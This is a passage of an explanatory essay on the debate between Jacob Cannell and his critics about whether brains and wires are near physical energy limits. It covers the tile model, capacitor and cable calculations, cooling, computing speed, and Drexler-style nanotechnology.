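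The most useful measurement for Cannell's estimate is an energy audit by William Levy and Victoria Calvert. Their preprint put computation in the human cortex below 0.2 watts. The version published in 2021 gives about 0.1 watts for computation, meaning the combining of incoming signals, and about 3.5 watts for communication, which includes sending spikes along fibres and releasing neurotransmitter. The computation figure happens to equal Cannell's minimum for 10¹⁴ multiplications per second at 8 bits, so synapses doing that many would be working at his limit. They could not do ten times as many at that precision, because that would take at least 1 watt. At 5 bits, 0.1 watts would be about 60 times his minimum for the same number of multiplications.

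Levy and Calvert's division also means that synaptic multiplication accounts for less than 3% of the energy the cortex uses to handle signals. Making that multiplication a million times more efficient would save about 0.1 watts. A much more efficient brain would have to use less energy to move its signals, so Cannell's estimate for wires affects the estimated total for the brain far more than his estimate for synapses.

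## The least energy needed to send a signal along a wire

Levy and Calvert's audit found that the cortex spends about 35 times as much energy on communication as on computation. If that is right, Cannell's case depends mainly on the energy used by the brain's wires. He argues that no practical wire as thin as these could carry the same signals using much less energy, and his argument starts from the 1 eV he assigns to a reliable bit.

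### A row of one-nanometre cells

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiny computers, which he calls tiles. Each tile holds a bit and copies it to its neighbour. Copying overwrites the neighbour's previous bit, so every step along the wire erases a bit and takes the energy needed to do that reliably. He sets the length of a tile to the electron's de Broglie wavelength, a length that quantum mechanics assigns to any moving particle. It is 1.2 nanometres for an electron with 1 eV of energy and 3.9 nanometres at 0.1 eV.

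A millimetre of wire is a million one-nanometre tiles long, so a bit crossing it takes about a million electronvolts. That is 160 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which Cannell rounds to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. He estimates about 10 femtojoules for a weaker signal, sent at a tenth of a volt with elaborate error correction. Wires in real chips fall in or near this range, and Cannell says his simple model repeatedly gave the right order of magnitude before he looked up the measured values.

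He names two ways around the limit, light and superconducting wires, which can both carry a signal without losing its energy at each step. He thinks optical parts are too bulky to replace the short wires inside a chip, because the wavelength of light is about a thousand times that of the electron. He considers superconductors even less practical.

Cannell applies the model to the brain using a total of about a billion metres of nerve fibre, with each stretch carrying an average of ten bits per second. At 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, this gives 1 watt, or 0.1 watts for less reliable signals. Levy and Calvert estimate that communication in the cortex uses 3.5 watts. Cannell concludes that the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of the limit for wires of that length and layout.

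He also thinks wire energy is why GPUs waste so much power when they imitate a brain. A large GPU keeps most of its data in memory chips about three centimetres away. Reading 10¹⁵ bits of connection weights over that distance takes about 3 kilojoules, so doing it a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain stores each weight in the synapse that uses it and sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, which is about 10,000 times less data. This argument relies only on the measured energy of real wires, so it holds even if the tile model is wrong.

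### The prize thread

The most thorough examination of the tile model came from a contest that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. He would judge entries himself, by whether they engaged with Cannell's technical claims in a way that moved the debate forward, not by who was right. Arguments about doom or fast takeoff did not count. If there were several serious entries, he would split the money.

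Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics and is named on a transistor patent, was one of the people who replied. He thought Cannell was wrong about wires but that the question was irrelevant to AI risk, and he joined in only after Gietelink Oldenziel encouraged him. He and Cannell exchanged about fifteen comments before Byrnes gave up. In June 2023 Byrnes set out his position in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*.

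### The whole wire as one bit

Byrnes starts with how a chip sends a bit. A transistor connects one end of a metal wire either to ground or to a supply of around 500 millivolts. Because metal conducts, the whole wire comes to that voltage, and a transistor at the far end responds to it. An electrical signal travelling at a good fraction of the speed of light crosses a 100-micrometre wire in about a picosecond. If the voltage takes a tenth of a nanosecond to rise, which is a hundred times longer, it rises almost evenly along the whole wire instead of travelling down it as a wave.

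In that case nothing is copied from one nanometre to the next. Landauer's limit applies to copying because two bits that could start in any of four combinations (00, 01, 10 or 11) end in one of two (00 or 11). Neighbouring stretches of a wire never hold different values, so no combinations disappear. Byrnes compared the tile model to treating every atom in the metal plate of a memory cell as a separate bit, then counting the energy of billions of copies each time the cell flips.

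Cannell defended the tiles by imagining the wire divided in half. A wire has to deliver about 1 eV to the device at its end for the bit to be reliable. The first half is itself a wire that has to deliver a bit to the second half, so the total must be at least 2 eV. Halving again gives 4 eV, and so on down to the smallest possible segment. The argument assumes that each half uses up its electronvolt in passing the bit on. If both halves share one voltage, they hold a single bit, and the 1 eV requirement applies to the pair.

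What a chip does lose is the energy needed to charge the wire. A wire and the metal around it form a capacitor, an object that stores charge in proportion to its voltage. With capacitance C and voltage V, the loss is proportional to

CV².

Byrnes takes the average loss per bit as half of this, since a wire changes voltage only when a bit differs from the one before. He first used too low a capacitance, and a commenter pointed to measurements of an Intel process that gave about 0.15 femtofarads per micrometre. He then adopted a figure of about 0.09, at which a wire at 500 millivolts loses about 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Resistance in a chip's thinnest wires delays the voltage change at the far end, but it doesn't change the energy lost in charging a wire from a fixed supply.

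The voltage is therefore what matters, and Byrnes argues that chips use far more of it than their wires need. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, which, like the barrier that protects a stored bit, has to be high compared with kT. Byrnes puts the voltage needed to control it at

20 kT/q ≈ 500 millivolts,

where q is the charge of one electron. A wire only has to carry a voltage that a receiver can tell from electrical noise, and for that he gives

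20 √(kT f Z) ≈ 0.7 millivolts.

Here f is the range of frequencies the receiver listens to, about 3 gigahertz, and Z is the wire's impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in a travelling signal, which is usually 50 to 100 ohms. The two voltages differ by a factor of about 700. Since losses go as the square, a wire run at the transistor's voltage loses about half a million times more energy than it has to. (The match with Yudkowsky's figure for the brain is an accident.)

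That factor is too large for the short wires that make up most of a chip. Byrnes says he could be persuaded that a bit needs up to about 20 kT, or 0.5 eV, however far it travels. At 11 femtojoules per millimetre, a one-millimetre wire now uses about 69,000 eV per bit, so a floor of 0.5 eV would allow a 130,000-fold saving. A ten-micrometre wire uses about 690 eV, which would allow a saving of about 1,300-fold. Both gaps are still very large, and neither is compatible with a limit of 1 eV per nanometre.

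### Why both models fit real chips

Cannell asked why his tile model would give such a close answer if it were wrong. The model implies that a wire holds one electron per volt for every 1.23 nanometres of its length, or 0.13 femtofarads per micrometre. A physicist commenting on *Brain Efficiency* had estimated the same capacitance from the ordinary geometry of a wire in its insulation. Cannell put the chance of a coincidence at "essentially epsilon".

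Byrnes calls the match between the two models a coincidence, but a less remarkable one than it looks, because they share most of their ingredients. Cannell's 1 eV and the transistor's supply of half a volt to a volt both reflect the barrier of a few tens of kT needed to keep thermal noise from carrying an electron over it. The lengths are related too, because the constants that set the size of atoms also link volts to nanometres. For example, two electrons a nanometre apart repel each other with an energy of 1.4 eV. So a typical chip wire at one volt holds roughly one extra electron for every one or two nanometres, which is about the length of Cannell's tile.

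The models give different results when the voltage changes. Cannell says that at 10 millivolts a tile needs a hundred electrons to hold its 1 eV, so lowering the voltage saves no energy. Under the capacitor formula, the loss at 10 millivolts is 10,000 times smaller than at one volt. Byrnes gave the example of a thin wire down the middle of a hollow metal tube ten times as wide, with vacuum between them. Setting the wire 10 millivolts above or below the tube takes 0.0012 femtojoules per millimetre, about 60,000 times less than the 81 femtojoules that Cannell was quoting at the time. A millimetre of that wire stores about 7.5 eV, which is several times the energy Cannell requires for a single bit.

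Cannell replied that 10 millivolts was unrealistic for a wire nanometres thick, and asked why the chip industry had failed to reach such low losses if the physics allowed them. Byrnes answered that every ordinary chip runs its wires at a voltage that suits its transistors, so measurements on these chips come from the narrow range where the two models agree.

The tile model's origins also weaken the case for Cannell's use of it. A commenter on Byrnes's post traced it to papers by Cavin and Zhirnov about a processor whose switches are as small and tightly packed as possible. Each switch's output in such a device has to reach about four other switches, and Cavin and Zhirnov calculated how many electrons must be spread along the connecting metal for each input to have a better than even chance of detecting one. The energy needed was about one switching energy per tile of metal. This is the energy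 needed to copy one output to several inputs, and the tiles are a convenient way to add it up. For long wires, according to the commenter, the same papers use the capacitor formula.

### A hundred metres of cable

Cannell said he would change his mind at once if someone found an ordinary room-temperature wire that used clearly less than 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, or 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Byrnes proposed coiling 30 metres of network cable in an insulated box, far from the equipment at either end, and sending 40 gigabits per second through it. Cannell's figure implies 2.4 watts of heat in the box. Byrnes expected less than 0.05 watts, because the signal going into the cable carries no more than that. Nobody reported doing the experiment.

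DaemonicSigil derived a minimum from theory alone. The noise power in a wire is kT multiplied by the bandwidth, and a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gives the most bits per second that a signal can carry through a given amount of noise. Together, these give a minimum of kT ln 2 per bit for a whole line, however long. Ege Erdil objected that the derivation would hold equally for light and left out the resistance of copper. He too found the tile model "unphysical and very strange", but suspected that something would go wrong for anyone who tried to beat it by many orders of magnitude. He suggested testing it on a fast cable over a long distance, though he doubted that this would work.

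A participant called spxtr, who works in nanoelectronics, then did the calculation for a real coaxial cable (a central wire inside a tubular conductor) nearly three centimetres thick. Its specified loss is 10.9 decibels per 100 metres at 5 gigahertz.

1. Send a signal of 1 watt into 100 metres of cable. A loss of 10.9 decibels leaves a fraction 10^(−1.09) of the power, so 0.081 watts come out and 0.919 watts turn into heat. (spxtr wrote 0.094 and 0.906, a slip that hardly affects the result.)
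2. The noise power is kT times the bandwidth. At 370 kelvin, near the cable's maximum temperature, and 5 gigahertz, it is 2.55 × 10⁻¹¹ watts.
3. Shannon's theorem gives the capacity as B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth, S the received signal and N the noise. The ratio S/N is about 3.2 billion, its logarithm to base 2 is 31.6, and the capacity is 158 gigabits per second.
4. Divide the heat by the bits per second and by the 100,000 millimetres of cable. The result is 0.058 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

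This is about 170 times below the bottom of Cannell's range and 34 times below the figure he said would change his mind. The result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. A hundred times more noise raises it only to 0.07 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and using a cable that loses 50 decibels instead of 10.9 less than doubles it. The calculation requires a receiver to extract 32 bits per second from each hertz of bandwidth, which ordinary receivers can't do. At a more practical 10 bits, the same watt would carry 50 gigabits per second and lose 0.18 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is still more than 50 times below the range. Weaker signals would use less energy per bit, since the bit rate falls much more slowly than the power.

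The calculation refutes any universal limit of about 1 eV per nanometre on signals in ordinary resistive metal. It doesn't apply directly to the brain's wires, which are much thinner than the cable. A brain of about a litre holds a billion metres of fibre, so the fibres' average cross-section is at most one square micrometre, several hundred million times less than the cable's. DaemonicSigil agreed that the argument doesn't carry over to chips either. A signal at 1 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 30 centimetres, longer than any wire on a chip, so a chip can't send short pulses down its wires as the cable does and has to charge each wire completely.

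### What Cannell gave up and what he kept

Cannell replied to spxtr that he had never proposed a lower bound for every kind of wire. He said that real cable equipment uses 1 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, as his model predicts. For example, he cited equipment that sends 10 gigabits per second over 100 metres and draws up to 5 watts, which comes to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. But spxtr pointed out that the 5 watts includes the electronics at the ends, and another of Cannell's figures was a manufacturer's "less than 1 watt" for cables of every length. Such figures give only an upper limit on the energy lost in the wire.

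He also estimated the cable's losses from how quickly electrons in copper scatter and lose energy. His estimate was no higher than spxtr's, but he guessed that practical losses would raise it about a hundredfold. He explained that he had left coaxial cables out of his essay because they are about as bulky as optical links and have no advantage over them.

In a comment under Byrnes's post he went further and called his use of the word "fundamental" in the original essay "regrettable". He had meant a trade-off between energy, size and speed in wires that lose signal energy along their length. Thicker wires or electromagnetic waves can use much less energy but take up more space. Carbon nanotubes, in which electrons travel about a thousand times further between collisions than in copper, might use as little as 0.1 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, but a device that sent single electrons through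 them would be much slower than copper.

His main evidence for this narrower claim is that nerve fibres, chips and cables use similar amounts of energy to send a signal. He puts the thinnest nerve fibres at around 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and fibres wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulating sheath, at about 5. He thinks it unlikely that evolution and engineering, optimising separately and with such different materials, would reach similar values by chance.

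The argument has some force, but the region is wide, since his own figures for nerve fibres differ by a factor of 20. The capacitor formula also accounts for the thin fibres. With textbook values for a nerve membrane, a capacitance of 0.01 farads per square metre and a swing of about 0.1 volts during a spike, a bare fibre 0.3 micrometres across needs about 94 femtojoules per spike per millimetre. Its capacitance is about a hundred times a chip wire's, and its squared voltage is about a hundred times smaller than that of a one-volt chip, so the energies are similar because two large differences happen to cancel.

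| Signal path | Femtojoules per bit per millimetre |
|---|---|
| Tile model, reliable signal | about 100 |
| Tile model, weak signal with error correction | about 10 |
| Thinnest nerve fibres (Cannell) | about 100 |
| Myelinated nerve fibres (Cannell) | about 5 |
| Chip wire at 500 millivolts (Byrnes's formula) | 11 |
| Coaxial cable carrying 1 watt (spxtr's example) | 0.06 |
| Vacuum-gap wire at 10 millivolts (Byrnes's example) | 0.0012 |

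Without the tile model, Cannell has no derivation showing that the brain's fibres use close to the minimum possible energy. He has good evidence that they are about as energy-efficient as the best mass-produced wires, which is enough to compare brains with current chips. How much more efficient a wire of that size could be depends on the material. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that copper conducts about a hundred million times better than salt water, the conductor in nerve fibres, so copper cores could be far thinner, leaving more room for insulation. The commenter estimated that this change alone would cut the energy used by the brain's myelinated wiring about 12-fold, and that a full redesign might cut it 100- to 1,000-fold. Cannell replied that the material makes no difference so close to the Landauer limit, but his reply relies on the tile model.

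### The award

Gietelink Oldenziel announced the winners on 24 July 2023 in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes each received $150, funded jointly by Cannell, Eli Tyre and Gietelink Oldenziel. Erdil won for pressing both sides to say exactly where they disagreed and for suggesting the cable test, DaemonicSigil for the calculations and simulation of bit erasure, and Byrnes for his patience and his written account. Gietelink Oldenziel also singled out four comments by spxtr, including the cable calculation.

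The exchanges had become bad-tempered by the end. Cannell complained that spxtr had not acknowledged that his model made roughly correct predictions, and spxtr called the model a "crackpot theory" and withdrew. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been sympathetic to Cannell's views and had given a talk on them, ended up sceptical. He wrote that he had not known how far they departed from established physics, and that the claims about tiles needed to be explained in much more detail and peer reviewed. He described himself as a layman, so his change of mind carries little weight on the physics. The cable calculation is better evidence, and any reader can check it.

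### Lower voltages and light

Byrnes never claimed that the savings would come soon. To run wires below a millivolt, a chip would need either a tiny voltage converter beside every transistor or a new kind of switch. A converter could be made from two blocks of piezoelectric material, which changes shape under a voltage and produces a voltage when squeezed. A small voltage would make one block squeeze the other, which, with the right shapes, would produce a much larger voltage. An IBM group worked on this and seems to have dropped it. One candidate for the new switch is a microscopic mechanical lever. It could carry a charge of a hundred or a thousand electrons, so a small voltage would move it despite thermal noise, but it might stick or wear out. Other candidates are transistors based on quantum tunnelling and switches based on magnetism.

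Most of these ideas come from Eli Yablonovitch of the University of California, Berkeley, who directed a research centre on low-energy electronics that received $50 million from the US National Science Foundation over ten years. Byrnes thinks at least some of them rest on sound physics, but says he is "not particularly holding [his] breath" for a factory to adopt one.

Recent work supports his caution. Engineers have built links that use small voltages on the wire and amplify them at the far end. Nishi, Poulton and colleagues (2023), at Nvidia, demonstrated one that could reach 190 femtojoules per bit over 1.2 millimetres of chip. That is about 160 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, no better than an ordinary wire, because over such a short distance the circuits at the two ends can use more energy than the wire. Lowering the voltage of the logic as well makes errors more likely. *Synthesis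 of signal processing algorithms with constraints on minimal parallelism and memory* (2025) concludes that correcting these errors reduces the energy saved, and that very low-voltage computing blocks won't be worth using in specialised low-power chips in the near future.

Links between chiplets, small chips that manufacturers package together as one processor, are still in Cannell's range. *CLIPGen* (2026) simulates such links using a model calibrated against a 2026 prototype. Its best design uses about 770 femtojoules per bit over 30 millimetres, or 26 per millimetre, while the other designs use 1,200 to 1,400 per bit. *CLIPGen* attributes the difference to the supply voltage, which is 0.8 volts in the best design and 1 volt in the rest. In the capacitor formula, energy rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.8 volts to 1 volt multiplies the energy by 1.56, from 770 femtojoules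 to about 1,200.

Optical links have improved more. A light signal uses almost the same energy whatever the distance, so an optical link uses less energy than an electrical wire beyond a certain length. In the model in *3D Electronic-Photonic Heterogenous Interconnect Platforms Enabling Energy-Efficient Scalable Architectures* (2025), that length is 15.1 millimetres. Lightwave Research Group's *Columbia Engineering Highlights Our New Nature Photonics Paper* (2025) reports a link from a Columbia University team that carries 800 gigabits per second at 120 femtojoules per bit. At Cannell's two rates, an electrical wire uses that much energy per bit over 1.2 to 12 millimetres, so such a link could compete with the longest wires on a chip, but not with the far more numerous short ones.

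Complete systems use more energy. At a 2025 conference, Celestial AI gave figures of about 2,400 femtojoules per bit for the electronics of its optical link and another 700 for the lasers, Converge Digest reported. *Panel-Scale Reconfigurable Photonic Interconnects for Scalable AI Computation* (2025) compares optical and electrical connections between processors and puts them at 1,170 and 1,380 femtojoules per bit, a difference within its margin of error, but the optical version carries twice the data over longer distances. *Link Quality Aware Pathfinding for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026) finds that long-reach optical links use more energy than short electrical ones at the distances between chiplets.

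Byrnes and Cannell agreed about optics in 2023. Byrnes knew of no plan to replace even 90% of the wire length on a chip with light, and none of these newer systems does so. Nvidia decided to put optical links into two networking chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the links would make those chips three and a half times more energy-efficient than their predecessors. But he said the technology was not yet reliable enough for the company's main GPUs, according to siliconindia's *Power-saving optical chip tech will need to wait for wider use*.

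## Size, cooling and speed

A smaller brain would have shorter wires, which use less energy. Cannell agrees that the brain is larger than its parts require, but he argues that heat prevents it from being much smaller. He also thinks a large, slow brain is better than a small, fast one when power is limited to 10 watts.

### How small the parts could be

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates the least space the brain's parts could occupy. By his figures, an 8-bit synapse needs about 100,000 charge carriers, and so as many molecules of one cubic nanometre each. If a tenth of synapses are that precise, together they need roughly 10¹⁸ cubic nanometres. A billion metres of wire one nanometre thick takes up about the same. The brain's volume is about a litre, or 10²⁴ cubic nanometres, which is roughly a million times what the parts need, or 100 times in radius. Cannell thinks a factor of 10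 is more realistic, because wires that carry signals quickly over long distances have to be thick.

### The radiation estimate

He then asks how hot a smaller brain would get. Every warm surface radiates heat, and the amount rises with the fourth power of its temperature. An object that produces power P and can lose heat only by radiating it from an area A settles at the temperature

T = (P / σA)^(1/4),

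where σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴. Cannell spreads 10 watts over 0.01 square metres. That is 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as strong sunlight delivers, and the formula gives 364 kelvin (91 °C). He says this would boil the blood if the body did not cool the brain.

The area he uses is too small. A square with sides of ten centimetres has an area of 0.01 square metres, but a one-litre sphere has a surface area of 0.048 square metres. With the larger area, the calculated temperature falls to 246 kelvin, or −27 °C.

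| Radius, with power fixed at 10 watts | Cannell's area | One-litre sphere, shrunk in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Present size | 364 K | 246 K |
| 10 times smaller | 1,150 K | 780 K |
| 100 times smaller | 3,640 K | 2,460 K |

(Cannell's own figures for the smaller brains are slightly higher, at 1,180 and 3,750 kelvin.)

The correction makes less difference than it seems to, because the formula describes a brain alone in empty space, while the walls of a room at 300 kelvin would radiate heat back at it. A one-litre brain in such a room would settle at about 329 kelvin (56 °C) if it could only radiate, so it needs cooling, and a much smaller brain using the same power would need much more. These temperatures don't measure how hard the cooling would be. When a reader asked why the radiation law mattered, Cannell answered that it gives the temperature without active cooling, and that for the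 brain this is "not a serious cooling challenge".

A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* used blood flow to estimate how hard the brain is to cool. About 45 litres of blood pass through the brain every hour. If the brain can safely run 3 °C warmer than the blood that reaches it, the blood can carry away about 160 watts, eight times what a 20-watt brain produces. The commenter concluded that brains could probably use about ten times as much energy without overheating, and that skull size limits them more tightly than heat does. As evidence, the commenter pointed to the gaps in a newborn's skull, which leave the brain poorly protected but give it room to grow.

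### Cooling by contact

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, rejected the radiation estimate in a comment on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. He used the law of conduction instead, because blood cools a brain and a heatsink cools a chip by direct contact. Under this law, the heat crossing each square metre is proportional to how steeply the temperature falls between the hot object and the coolant.

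He combined this law with Cannell's account of wires. Halve the brain's radius, and its wires become half as long, so it uses half the power. Its surface shrinks to a quarter, so each square metre has to pass twice as much heat. But the layer between the hot interior and the coolant is now half as thick, so the temperature falls twice as steeply and twice as much heat gets through. In symbols,

C₁T_S R / R² = C₂(T_S − T_E) / R,

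where R is the radius, T_S the temperature of the brain, T_E the temperature of the coolant, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. R cancels, so the smaller brain runs no hotter than the larger one. Wentworth said he was least sure of the step about the thinner layer.

He added that an engineer could use a colder coolant. By his figure, the temperature difference between brain and blood is at most about 2.5 °C, and liquid nitrogen would make the difference about a hundred times larger. Both men agreed that a colder coolant saves no energy overall. A computer at a tenth of room temperature could in principle use a tenth of the energy, but its refrigerator would use up the energy saved.

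Cannell objected that only the wires use less energy in a smaller brain. A synapse does the same work whatever the distance to the next one, so its power stays fixed while the brain's surface area shrinks with the square of the radius. How much this matters depends on how the brain's energy is divided between wires and synapses. The table shows how much more heat each square metre of a shrunken brain's surface would have to pass, compared with today's.

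| Where the energy goes | 10 times smaller in radius | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| All in wires (Wentworth) | 10 times | 100 times |
| 97% in wires, 3% in synapses (Levy and Calvert's audit of the cortex) | 12.5 times | 375 times |
| Half in each (Cannell's minimum estimates) | 55 times | 5,050 times |
| All in synapses, so power stays fixed | 100 times | 10,000 times |

If Wentworth's rule holds, the first row needs no extra cooling. The second row needs little extra cooling for a tenfold reduction, but more for a hundredfold one. The second row is also somewhat optimistic, because Levy and Calvert's figure for communication includes the energy used to release neurotransmitter, which shorter wires would not reduce.

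Cannell's other objection was that, for a given pump and temperature limit, cooling sets a minimum size for a device. Coolant can absorb only so much heat before it is as hot as the device, and the flow that can reach the device grows with its surface area. He granted that the brain is nowhere near the technological limits of cooling, but said that pumping takes energy and the brain has only about 20 watts available.

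This is a good reason why an animal's brain might not be smaller, but it doesn't limit engineers in the same way. By Cannell's figures, a 2021 GPU sheds nearly a million watts per square metre, about 5,000 times the rate of a one-litre brain and roughly the rate needed for the hundredfold reduction in the third row. Chips have to be flat and thin to shed this much heat, which limits how many wires can connect them to their memory. Heat also limits the gains from smaller transistors. Cannell estimates that a GPU at the end of Moore's law could hold 100 times as many transistors as in 2021 but be only about three times as energy-efficient, so running all of them at full speed would take an unrealistic 10 kilowatts.

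One participant took the argument to mean that the brain is its present size because cooling is a burden for an animal, not because evolution missed an easy improvement. Wentworth tentatively accepted this, but said we could then learn almost nothing about AI from it, because a machine's designer faces different constraints. The participant replied that an obviously oversized brain would have been evidence of other missed improvements, and so a reason to expect a faster takeoff. The cooling argument therefore has some value, but only as indirect evidence about evolution. Cannell himself said the scaling of temperature with size was "not one of the more core claims", and that correcting it probably wouldn't change his conclusion much.

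### Why the brain is slow

Chips tick about a million times faster than neurons can fire, and their signals travel about a million times faster, so in either machine a signal can cover about ten centimetres in one cycle. Low voltage doesn't explain the brain's slowness. Cannell calculates that a digital circuit running at the brain's 70 millivolts could still switch millions of times a second.

Cannell thinks the brain is slow because of energy. If each operation takes a fixed amount, power rises in step with speed. A machine built like the brain, with devices that both store a weight and multiply by it, would use 10 watts at 1 kilohertz (a thousand ticks per second), 10 kilowatts at 1 megahertz and 10 megawatts at 1 gigahertz. *Brain Efficiency* gives the gigahertz machine a surface temperature well above the sun's. Wentworth pointed out that this part of the case against fast brains fails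 along with the radiation estimate, and Cannell said he should have written "uncooled". Another commenter calculated that water flowing at 100 metres per second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres, and warming from 0 to 100 °C, would remove 400 megawatts. Even at a tenth of that speed, the water would remove four times the heat the gigahertz machine produces.

The argument about power doesn't depend on cooling. With a fixed amount of power, a machine can move only so much information each second, so its designer has to choose between a large memory used slowly and a small one used quickly. For example, a machine limited to 10¹⁴ weight readings per second, about the rate of synaptic events in the brain, can read 10¹⁴ different weights once a second each, or 100,000 weights a billion times a second each.

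Cannell argues that a large, slow machine is far more capable than a small, fast one, because the small one would forget what it had learned and have to keep relearning it. He estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime, after compression, and that the synapses can store about the same amount. He doubts this is a coincidence. However, people forget most of what they see, so it isn't clear why the two numbers should match. His other evidence is that primates, whales and elephants separately evolved very large brains, along with lifespans of 40 years or more in which to fill them.

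This explains why a 10-watt brain should be slow but, as a commenter pointed out, it gives little reason to expect a machine with more power to be slow. By Cannell's arithmetic, a machine as efficient as the brain could think a thousand times faster on 10 kilowatts, which would cost about $20,000 a year in power and cooling at his prices.

No such machine exists yet, and Cannell's better reply was that GPUs can't make this trade. One GPU can do roughly as many operations per second as a brain, but it has less than a thousandth of the memory, so holding a brain-sized network takes about 1,000 GPUs. Fetching weights from memory is so slow that the GPUs have to use each weight for many calculations at once. They therefore run 1,000 copies of the network at about human speed, and a million GPUs would run a million copies at the same speed. Cannell expects this to change with neuromorphic hardware,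 which doesn't have to fetch its weights. He compared a neuromorphic machine running minds at 100 times human speed with a conventional machine of the same price running them at human speed.

Fast signals also weaken the link between size and cooling. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* imagined two brains a kilometre apart, joined by optical fibre. Light would cross that distance in about five microseconds, while a nerve signal takes about a millisecond to cross one brain. A machine that thought at the brain's pace could therefore spread its parts over many kilometres, which would make them easy to cool.

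### Serial and parallel machines

Yudkowsky valued speed for a different reason. A fast machine can imitate a thousand slow ones by doing their work in turn, but a thousand slow machines can't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. He thought it obviously followed that a skilled builder could make a general intelligence with fewer total operations per second if the machine could perform a billion of them in sequence each second instead of a hundred.

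The brain may be wasting memory because it has so little time to compute. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* gave the example of a program that has to calculate the sine of a number in two clock ticks. It has no time for arithmetic, so it must look up the answer in an enormous table. With ten ticks it could use a smaller table, and with 200 it would need none. Similarly, evolution could never have found a method of recognising images that took 1,000 sequential steps, however few operations it needed overall, because at 10 milliseconds a step it would take ten seconds.

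Cannell agreed that this was a good point and that parallel methods tend to use somewhat more operations. He replied that counting operations leaves out the energy and time needed to fetch data. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a purely serial computer ten centimetres across that fetches data from random places in its memory can do only a few billion operations a second, however small its transistors. The best possible parallel machine of the same size could do up to 10¹⁶ times as many. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he adds that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them by performing one instruction at a time. The same chip could do tens of thousands of low-precision multiplications per clock cycle, or billions if its designers built it like a brain. In his view, "Physics in practice only permits efficient parallel computation."

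Cannell showed that a parallel machine can perform vastly more operations than a serial one, but Yudkowsky's claim was that a serial thinker would need fewer. Both can be true, in which case parallel hardware is better unless the serial method saves an enormous number of operations. One commenter on Cannell's essay thought that fast serial machines would obviously have some abilities that people lack, but was about 80% confident that Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a huge advantage on the tasks that matter most. The commenter argued that recent computing had found no way to recognise patterns with much less computation.

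The success of neural networks on GPUs supports Cannell, since the networks do most of their computation in parallel. But parallel and serial processing can be combined. The commenter with the sine example suggested attaching a small, fast serial processor to a large parallel one, and AI systems already use both methods. The strongest Go programs use a neural network to judge positions and a step-by-step search to look ahead, and they play far better with the search than without it. Language models now often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, with each word depending on those before it.

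### How fast digital minds could run

*Brain Efficiency* states that a superintelligence on ordinary hardware would have little speed advantage over an artificial brain, provided that both use the same kind of hardware and clock rate. Wentworth objected that this condition excludes any advantage in hardware speed by definition. Cannell explained that his claim was about the number of steps a thought takes. Because neurons are so slow, brains had to evolve to complete each thought in very few steps, and he doubts that a machine could use many fewer. The claim does not rule out fast thinking, since a machine that took the same number of steps a million times faster would think a million times faster.

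He accepts that consequence. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he lists speed as one of the two main ways AIs will differ from people, the other being that they need not die and can keep learning indefinitely. He expects the two together to bring "enormous transformation". In a comment there, he also counts speed among the great advantages of digital minds, but says very fast ones will have to use brain-like designs that are highly parallel and do little in sequence.

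Language models already read much faster than people. A model in training can process all the words of a text at once, because the text already exists. Its advantage in writing is much smaller, because it has to write one token (a word or part of one) at a time, with each depending on the last. Commercial models typically write tens to hundreds of tokens per second. Cannell puts human thought at about 10 tokens per second, so the models write a few times to a few tens of times faster than that. People speak at about three tokens per second.

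## Cells, molecular machines and nanotechnology

Yudkowsky and Cannell disagree about cells much as they do about brains. Yudkowsky thinks a good enough engineer could build molecular machines that far outperform living cells. Cannell thinks evolution has already built about the best such machines that physics allows. Their disagreement matters to the debate over fast takeoff because self-copying molecular machines might give an AI new hardware within days, without waiting for chip factories.

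### Drexler's factory

Most of these ideas go back to the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he imagined "assemblers", tiny roaming robots that bond atoms together in chosen patterns. His more technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a stationary factory, an idea now known as atomically precise manufacturing. The factory's machinery would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where the designer wants, a process called mechanosynthesis. Open Philanthropy, which looked into the subject as a possible global danger, reports that Drexler has more confidence in the factory than in the assemblers.

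In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle, who advocate the idea, describe how the factory would work. Sorting machinery selects and orients small organic molecules from a solution, and devices like conveyor belts press them together into blocks about a micrometre across. Robot arms join the blocks into larger ones, and bigger, slower arms join those, producing a one-kilogram object in about an hour. The factory would also weigh about a kilogram, so it could copy itself in the same time if it could make all its own parts.

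| Property | Claim in *Nanosystems* | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one molecular device | over 10⁶ operations per second | A ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, adds about 20 amino acids (some 300 atoms) per second |
| Time to assemble 1 kilogram | under 10⁴ seconds (2.8 hours) | *E. coli* bacteria double in 20 minutes in rich broth |
| Tensile strength (resistance to being pulled apart) | over 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals | Structural steel: about 5 × 10⁸ |
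| Energy lost when a logic gate switches | under 10⁻²¹ joules | Landauer limit: 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
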